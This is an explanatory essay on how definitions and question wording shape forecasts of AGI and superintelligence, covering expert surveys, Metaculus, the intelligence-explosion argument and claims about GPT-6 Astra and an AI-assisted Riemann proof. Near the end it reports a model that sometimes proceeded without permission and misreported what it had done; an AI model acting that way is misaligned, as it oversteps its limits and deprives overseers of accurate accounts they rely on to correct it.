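AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, and the figures for it come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The numbers of respondents are totals for each survey, and far fewer people answered any one question. In 2023, 1,714 researchers gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. AI Impacts has also revised some of the dates slightly. It first published the 2022 figure for HLMI as 2059, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) put FAOL 122 years away, which would be 2138.

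These dates are the years in which the respondents' average probability reached 50%, rather than the middle answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, then averaged all the curves.

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in any occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and it could arrive earlier, because people also do things that belong to no occupation. Yet respondents put FAOL 56 to 104 years after HLMI. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs about AI, and chance differences between them can't plausibly explain a gap this large. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people answered differently because the questions were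 phrased differently.

Respondents may have thought of an occupation as more than its tasks, but their answers are still inconsistent. A manager has to decide what to do next and take responsibility when it goes wrong, and "every task" should include both because they are things people do at work.

The inconsistency also appears in forecasts for single jobs. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degrees in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years. Those asked about occupations instead put the automation of AI researchers' work 109 years away. They put the automation of all jobs slightly earlier, at 104 years, but one job can't be automated after all jobs have been. The five-year difference could easily be noise in such small groups, but the difference between 30 and 109 years is much harder to dismiss.

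Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that the reason was still unclear to them after the latest survey. They mention two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same study, adds that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may answer about adoption despite the instruction.

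The assumption about disruption probably explains little of the difference. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. The FAOL date was already more than three times as far off as the HLMI date, even though few people would have expected science to collapse in that period.

Physical work doesn't look like the main cause either. Respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics as the last to be automated, followed by the sciences. If they had mainly doubted robots' physical skills, we would expect them to have named more manual jobs, such as electrician, and fewer mathematical ones. The remaining candidates are the sequence of questions, which made respondents think hard about difficult cases, and the possibility that they were imagining employers replacing their staff. AI Impacts could test the effect of the sequence by asking some respondents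 about FAOL without the preceding questions.

The choice of question also affects the apparent trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for FAOL moved 28 years later, so a journalist could have reported either that experts had barely changed their minds or that they had become much more pessimistic about progress. Both dates have since moved closer to the present. The number of years between them has nearly halved, but FAOL is still about four times as far away as HLMI.

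Forecasts also move when the definition stays the same and only the question is worded differently. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the year in which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half for its chance of being feasible within a fixed number of years. Both versions should produce the same curve of probability over time. In 2023, answers to the first version put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while answers to the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight, because nobody knows which is more accurate. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) objects that no statistical analysis supported this effect in the 2016 survey, but it appeared again in 2022 and 2023.

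Grace and colleagues also estimated a date in a third way. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then extended that pace into the future. The typical result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. Most other forecasts based on expert judgement were also closer to the HLMI date. This is some reason to trust the earlier date more, although these forecasts could all be wrong.

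Even the HLMI date is for something more demanding than AGI as most people define it. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi calls "every task" a very high bar and points out that it isn't limited to intellectual tasks. Google DeepMind's "most cognitive tasks" is a much weaker requirement, so the same respondents, if consistent, would have given it an earlier date. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also used HLMI differently, to mean a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person.

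### Two kinds of general AI on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online platform where people publish forecasts and see how accurate they were, has separate questions about the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. Each question has a list of criteria, and a single system has to meet all of them.

| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes for human in a text-only test, at the standard of the silver medal in an old chatbot competition, the Loebner Prize | Passes for human for two hours, with images and audio, while judges try to expose it |
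| Knowledge and reasoning | Scores 90% on puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to, and matches the top quarter of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | Scores at least 75% in every subject of a broad set of exams, and 90% on average |
| Programming | Nothing | Solves 90% of a set of job-interview problems at the first attempt |
| Video games | Explores all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Nothing |
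| Physical work | Nothing | Assembles a complicated model car from written instructions |
| Median forecast, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The medians are just over four years apart. This gap is better evidence about definitions than a comparison between two surveys, because both questions are on Metaculus and attract the same sort of forecaster. But forecasters choose which questions to answer, so some of the difference could come from who answered each one.

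The general system has to do more in most rows. Its conversation test is much harder, and the model car task requires robotics. A forecaster who expected robots to lag four years behind chatbots could explain the whole difference by the robotics requirement alone. But the weaker checklist includes a video game that the stronger one omits, so a system could in principle count as general without counting as weakly general.

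Neither checklist mentions jobs. A system that passed every test on the stronger one might still fail at a project that lasts several months, so it would not count as AGI under METR's working definition. Some of the items also measure things other than ability. The weaker question requires that a system has seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training, so a language model that had read hundreds of them on the internet would fail however good it was at mathematics. Both questions concern the date when somebody devises, tests and publicly announces the system, and a company might have one long before anyone tests it on, for example, a 1980s Atari game.

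Forecasts on the stronger question have moved a good deal while its title has stayed the same. Grace and colleagues report a median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. In July 2026 the median was October 2032, a little later than the year before. The eight-year fall from 2023 to 2025 is twice the gap between the forecasts for the two definitions, and presumably reflects what forecasters learned about AI over that period.

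### A demanding definition and a conditional date

The latest date among recent forecasts of AGI comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047. The institute collected the forecasts in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI has several parts:

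- the system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by how people performed in 2025;
- it does so in every occupation that is mainly non-physical;
- within each occupation, it does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour;
- it is commercially available.

Because the definition covers "every" profession, a system that did 99% of the tasks in law, accounting and programming would still fail if it did only 85% of those in one obscure profession. The date therefore depends on the occupation that is hardest to automate. The definition is unusually complete, and even specifies the date at which human performance is measured. But the institute isn't entirely consistent. In a footnote, it describes the same question as one about outperforming "the top human performance" on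 the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter comparison.

HLMI is harder to achieve than the panel's milestone in some ways. It includes physical work, covers all tasks rather than nine-tenths of them, and requires machines to be cheaper than workers. Yet its date in the latest AI Impacts survey is eight years earlier than the panel's. The panel's definition is stricter in other ways, since the system has to be on sale and beat the best tenth of professionals. But if the dates depended only on how much a machine has to do, one would expect HLMI to come later.

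The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. An expert who thinks that companies will sell an AGI system in 2040, but that colleagues will argue until 2045 about whether it is AGI, should answer 2045. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* had criticised the institute for reporting answers to another question of this kind as plain probabilities, and it changed the wording of its report.

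The 2050 date is also conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The unconditional chance therefore passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 by linear interpolation.

This calculation is rough, because the forecaster with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. But its direction is clear, because a conditional date is earlier than an unconditional one whenever a forecaster thinks the event may never happen, or may happen only after the deadline.

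Another survey that year used a less demanding definition and got a much earlier date. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October poll of 103 AI researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 47% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within two years, and 66% within five, so the median answer was around 2029. The sample was small, and these researchers may have expected AGI sooner than the panel did under any definition.

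### What separates 2028 from 2050

The median for weakly general AI on Metaculus is 2028, and the panel's median for AGI is 2050. The 22-year gap could exist because the forecasters defined the event differently, because one of the dates is conditional, or because the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

Conditioning narrows the published gap between the two forecasts, so it can't explain any of it. Without the condition, the panel's date would be about 2057 and the forecasts would be 29 years apart. Differences in definitions and beliefs must therefore account for more than the published gap.

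The four-year gap between the forecasts for the two Metaculus questions is the only direct measurement of how much the definition changes these forecasters' dates. The panel's definition may well be harder to meet than either Metaculus definition, since it covers every non-physical occupation, but no comparable group has answered both the panel's question and the Metaculus questions. The logistic example gives some idea of how far a forecast could move if weakly general AI corresponds to half of all tasks, though that figure is assumed for convenience.

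| What the panel's definition requires | Years due to the definition | Years left for beliefs and everything else |
|---|---|---|
| No more than Metaculus's general system | 4 | 25 |
| 90% of all tasks, in the logistic example | 7 | 22 |
| 99% | 14 | 15 |
| 99.9% | 21 | 8 |

The definition could therefore account for anything from about a seventh of the 29 years to nearly three quarters. The lower rows of the table could be right, because a system that can do 90% of the tasks in its worst occupation could probably do a much larger share in most of the others. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL are 56 years apart, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. This suggests that wording alone could produce a gap larger than the whole 29 years.

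Differences in belief could also be small or very large. They are easiest to see when different people answer the same question:

- On AGI, the panel's experts and superforecasters were three years apart.
- The panel also forecast when an AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, succeeding 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.
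- In 2016, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. By 2023 respondents from Asia expected it only 11 years earlier than everyone else.

The first two suggest that well-informed groups differ by only a few years when they answer the same question, which would make the definition the main cause of the gap. The third is an exception. Metaculus users might also differ from the panel's experts by more than the superforecasters did. The typical expert was also very unsure, with half of the conditional probability outside the 26 years from 2039 to 2065. An expert could think 2040 quite possible and still give a median of 2050.

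Some evidence suggests the panel was too cautious, at least about the near future. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours at that success rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. This was one test of one kind of work, and it provides little evidence about the hardest non-physical occupation.

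Recent forecasting records don't show which side has better beliefs either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group predicted 2025 progress slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still date HLMI decades apart because they disagree about what has to happen after that.

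More forecasts of the present kind would not settle how to divide the 29 years between definition and belief, because the effect of changing the definition depends on what the forecaster believes. In the logistic example, AI takes 14 years to go from half of all tasks to 99% if the scale is three years, but 28 years if it is six. If a forecaster with a scale of three years uses the easier definition and one with a scale of six uses the harder one, their dates are 28 years apart. Changing the definition first attributes 14 of those years to the definition and 14 to belief. Changing the belief first attributes all 28 to the definition, because both forecasters expect AI to do half of all tasks by the same date.

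The Forecasting Research Institute could at least measure the effect of the definition within one group by giving a random half of its panel Metaculus's definition of weakly general AI and the other half the Institute's own, then asking both for an unconditional date. If the first half answered 2030, the experts would roughly agree with Metaculus about how fast AI is improving, and nearly all of the gap would be due to the definition. If they answered 2045, most of the gap would be due to a real disagreement about AI.

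## How far is superintelligence from human-level AI?

The time between human-level AI and superintelligence depends on how both are defined, and changing either definition can move that milestone's date by decades. Genewein and colleagues put AGI at roughly the level of the median person and superintelligence above the level of tens of thousands of coordinated experts. By these definitions, a machine that had just reached AGI would still have to surpass the most capable people and then outperform a whole research field.

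Under other definitions, there is no gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. If a forecaster uses "human-level" to mean as good as the best expert in every field, and superintelligence is defined relative to typical people, as in Bostrom's 2014 definition, then AI reaches both milestones at the same time.

The interval can also depend on how many copies of a machine its owner can run. A machine that only equals the best specialists might meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence if 50,000 fast copies worked together. They estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms need about a third as much computing for the same result. At that rate, a company could go from running one copy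 to running 50,000 in less than five years, even if the machine itself never improved. A company that started with 5,000 copies would reach 50,000 in about a year.

Genewein and colleagues describe four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, new methods of building AI, large groups of cooperating systems, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up research on AI. Most predictions of a short interval between the two rely on recursive improvement.

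Bostrom's 2014 book classifies a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence as fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Governments could pass laws during a slow transition, but in a fast one people would hardly have time to notice what was happening.

### From AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into formal steps, so that a critic would have to say which one fails. He starts with three definitions:

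- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, who had heard him present the argument in a talk, complained that he refused to define any of these terms. The published definitions answer only part of that complaint, because nobody has a scale for measuring how much more intelligent a person is than a mouse.

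The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also applies only "absent defeaters", which are anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to try. A successful ban on AI research would be a defeater, so it would not refute the argument.

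Chalmers gives two reasons to accept the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Even if intelligence evolved on hardly any planets, intelligent beings would always find themselves on one where it had. Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly for this reason.

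The second premise requires an "extendible" method of building AI, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but they don't know how to produce greater intelligence. Programs and learning algorithms are usually much easier to improve. Brain simulation best supports the first premise but helps least with the second. It is not obviously extendible, because a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Chalmers replies that simulated brains running on fast hardware could help researchers find an extendible method.

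The second premise also covers all the progress from the level of an average person to that of the most intelligent one. In chess, machines took more than twenty years to go from average player to champion, which is slow but still "within decades".

The third premise is the hardest to establish. Chalmers imagines a chain of machines, each of which designs a successor more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed amount. A long enough chain should reach AI++. The chain continues only if a system that is more intelligent by some percentage is also better at designing intelligent systems by at least as large a percentage. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.

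Whether a chain of machines, each designing the next, reaches AI++ can depend on this thesis. If AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence and each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the chain needs 49 generations. To finish within 30 years, each generation can take at most a little over seven months on average. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the people who started the chain.

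The percentages also assume a scale of intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. On a logarithmic scale, for example, a hundredfold increase may amount to only two points. He therefore limits the argument to scales that roughly match people's intuitions about intelligence.

### Objections to the third premise

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to intelligence amplifying itself. He answers that a 10% gain would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next gain larger. As evidence, he suggests that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between producing a computer and producing nothing important. But Turing drew on other people's mathematics, and teams of engineers built the machines, so the example doesn't isolate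 the contribution of his own ability. Thorstad argues that neither this defence nor Bostrom's overcomes the reasons to expect slower growth.

Twenty-six articles responded to Chalmers's paper. In one of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, pointed out that his definitions rule this out, since every step has a minimum size. This answers the formal objection, but a definition can't guarantee that any machine will be able to take the next step. Chalmers accepted that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

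Chalmers also reported a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher could train even better teachers, who would train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". He suspects that this fails because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because the brain limits what anyone can learn. Defenders of the intelligence explosion argument have to explain why machines are different. One possible answer is that engineers can give a machine more memory and processors, which no teacher can do for a pupil.

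The economist Robin Hanson had the opposite complaint, that Chalmers's conclusion is too weak to matter. He argued that IQ scores and human culture were already improving and would eventually reach AI++ on their own. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, so three centuries would add only 90 points, enough for AI+ at most. Chalmers's conclusion is stronger than Hanson allows, but a transition "within decades" could still be slow by Bostrom's classification.

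Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't assume intelligence is a single quantity. It assumes that some ability, such as programming, can amplify itself, and that this ability correlates with others people care about. Jagged capability makes the correlation doubtful, since machines might become vastly better at programming without becoming much better at negotiating. Chalmers suggests that machines that program very well could still build separate systems that negotiate well, but he considers the strength of the correlation an open question.

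He considers motivation the most likely obstacle. People may choose not to build AI+, or an AI+ may conclude that creating a more intelligent successor is not in its interests.

### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts how long the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. They surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate the probability that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point and within thirty years.

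| Group | Replies | Median for 2 years | Median for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

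The overall figure is as high as 75% largely because the most confident group, people at the AGI conferences, supplied 42% of the replies. Giving the four groups equal weight lowers it to about 64%. Müller and Bostrom summarise the result as experts expecting superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI, but the most-cited authors gave this only an even chance.

The survey defined both ends of the interval unusually clearly, since both questions are about most professions and differ only in the standard of performance, which rises from a typical human to far above the best one. Müller and Bostrom interpret the 10% as a low probability of a fast takeoff, although a transition of up to two years would usually count as moderate by the definitions in Bostrom's book.

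These answers are now mainly of historical interest. The respondents had never seen a large language model. More of them picked cognitive science than artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, as one of the research approaches most likely to lead to HLMI.

### A ladder of five milestones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely avoids the term AGI and divides the interval into steps. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that it published in April 2025. Its model simulates how quickly AI could take over AI research, and uses these milestones:

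| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can do all the coding at a company that is trying to build AGI, replacing its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can fully automate AI research and development, making all human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Leads the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median researcher |
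| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equals or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The top three rows concern only AI research, so a system could meet all three and still be a poor doctor. The group calls its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". The name "superhuman AI researcher" is also slightly misleading, because the system's research taste (its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) only has to match that of the best human researcher.

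TED-AI is nearly the same as a machine that equals the best specialist in every field. Such a machine would still fall short of this definition of ASI, and chess gives an idea of how far. If the median professional player is rated 2,500 and the best 2,850, a program needs a rating of 3,550 to lead the best player by twice the 350-point difference between the two players. The 2,500 is only an assumption, but in the ratings that AI Impacts collected, programs overtook the best human in 2006 and reached about 3,550 around 2020. People did most of the development over those 14 years, and automated research might cover a similar distance faster.

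The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence varies by field. Where the best professionals are hardly better than the median, a machine slightly better than the best would count as superintelligent. But it would fall far short of Chalmers's standard, which requires a machine to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

### Which milestone has the date?

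In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder is mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's is mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians were late 2029 and early 2032. They moved their dates mainly because AI was improving at long coding tasks faster than they had expected.

The mid-2028 date is a forecast for the automated coder, the lowest level on the group's scale, though a newspaper could easily report it as a forecast of AGI or even superintelligence. An automated coder replaces a company's programmers and nobody else. When the group uses "AGI" in its charts, it means TED-AI, which is three levels higher.

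In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three years. The remaining 40% covers ASI arriving later or never. By linear interpolation, the chance passes 50% after a little over two years. Adding this to his mid-2030 median for the automated coder gives a rough date of late 2032 for ASI, although the sum of two medians is not exactly the median of the total.

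With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project's model gave a 26% chance of ASI within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. He used his own judgement to raise both figures, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

The interval is also very sensitive to how quickly research taste improves as AI systems get more effective compute. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland explained that he expects slower improvement than Kokotajlo does. Changing only this setting from Kokotajlo's value to Lifland's increases the time between the automated coder and ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years.

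The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again, but made very fast transitions less likely. The earlier model had left out the time companies need to retrain a system before they can benefit from a better algorithm. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast, worried that there might be other such delays, so he assumed a 25% chance that some unknown bottleneck would make the transition from automated coder to TED-AI take at least six months.

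The update also says all its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow development should therefore give later dates, even if they agree with the group about the technology.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Kokotajlo's forecast relies partly on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the estimate from surveys of Anthropic's employees rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months to April 2026. A study by METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees may overestimate how much their company's product helps them. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2.

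Kokotajlo assumes that the uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Starting from an uplift of 2, that quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. It takes about 13 months from Anthropic's figure of 4, and about 44 from METR's lowest figure, so even this large disagreement about current uplift moves the date by less than three years. The doubling time also matters, because if it were ten months, the 21 months would become 42. His estimate of the doubling time relies heavily on the same employee surveys, but the growth rate would still be right if employees exaggerated by the same proportion each time.

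Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because researchers still have to decide which experiments to run, then wait for a limited supply of computers to run them. The AI Futures Project underestimated such limits in its earlier work. Its December 2025 model placed a milestone similar to the automated coder up to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that milestone, partly to account for diminishing returns, which the old model had ignored.

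Some evidence suggests that AI is also acquiring research taste. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matches human experts on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. This is a good sign for automated research, but the hardest research decisions, such as which problem to work on, often can't be checked for months.

None of these measurements shows that the feedback can sustain itself. AI companies have been adding computers while AI has been helping their programmers, so faster progress could come from either. If the feedback were self-sustaining, progress would keep accelerating even on a fixed supply of computers, because each improvement in AI would make the next one come sooner.

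The AI Futures Project's model tests a version of this by letting only research taste improve after AI has taken over all AI research. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling took a year, ten would take about 26 years. In the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took only about 70% as long as the one before, so if the first took a year, infinitely many would fit into three years and four months. Each doubling is faster than the last in 38% of the new model's simulations. In the other 62%, research taste alone can't keep progress accelerating, and reaching ASI quickly depends much more on how fast companies can add computing power.

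## Has any of these thresholds already been passed?

The most prominent claim that AGI has arrived came from OpenAI on 3 September 2026, when it released its GPT-6 Astra model. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

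Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there". He expected people looking back in a couple of years to date the creation of AGI to about the time of Astra's release. Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing term. Brockman was giving a personal opinion, and nobody can test whether a system has reached a "spiritual concept".

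Blaise Agüera y Arcas makes a more definite argument for an earlier date. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in September 2026. To predict the next word of any text, a model has to learn a good deal about the world as well as grammar. He therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak and still play chess, but he sees no such clean separation between language and reasoning in these models. This is a good argument that the models are general, but it doesn't show that they are reliable.

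Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. That counts against calling Astra superintelligent, but most definitions of AGI don't require a machine to do anything people can't.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize published its own results for Astra on launch day. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

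Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the earlier parts of a long game. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including "none". So Astra's main difficulty with the standard harness was probably keeping track of what it had already worked out.

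OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

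ARC Prize is right when it comes to comparing models with one another. On a like-for-like basis, Astra's 62.7% is still an enormous improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players don't forget their reasoning after every move.

With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures come from tests of about 500 members of the public and count only the players who completed each level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after machines could solve the games. The games are closed puzzles, though, so this result doesn't show whether Astra could learn a job.

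### How long can people leave a system alone?

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", and Astra's results are weaker on autonomy. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate an entire multi-step workflow. The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but Astra scored lowest on the test most like running a process without supervision.

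GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid work, gives a more favorable result. Judges compare a model's output with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. In December 2025, according to Infobae, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking had won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons. Because that figure includes ties, it doesn't show that the model outperformed the professionals most of the time. The assignments were also complete and well specified, whereas many jobs include working out what the assignment should be.

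METR measures the length of the tasks a system can complete alone, defined as the time a human expert would need for them. On its May 2026 chart, the best model it had measured with confidence, Claude Opus 4.6, could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, but only 70-minute tasks 80% of the time. A newer Anthropic model managed about three hours at 80%. Even at that rate, an employee would fail at one task in five and still need a supervisor. These figures are older than Astra, and METR's tasks were becoming too short to test the best systems, so the limits in late 2026 were probably higher.

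None of these tests records how often a person would have to step in. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. A system like that might be able to do the work, but its users would have to keep checking on it.

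### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can surpass the best people at something very hard. In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The company wrote out the full result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof (Computational Complexity, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

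The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had gone unproven since 1859. His proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for anyone to read. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library nevertheless certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

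A checker can confirm that a proof has no gaps, but someone also has to make sure that it proves the right theorem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the proof does. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, and they are unlikely to all share a bug, so there is little reason to doubt it.

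The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understood the proof yet. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a version of about 76,000 lines that a group at Anthropic, again using Claude, published on 25 November. By then the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had written 265 pages explaining the ideas, with several steps still missing. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, was still deciding how to apply rules it had written before AI could produce such a proof.

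Claude worked with Alpöge, who says he directed the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". It is unclear how far Claude would have got without Alpöge, or with someone less skilled directing it.

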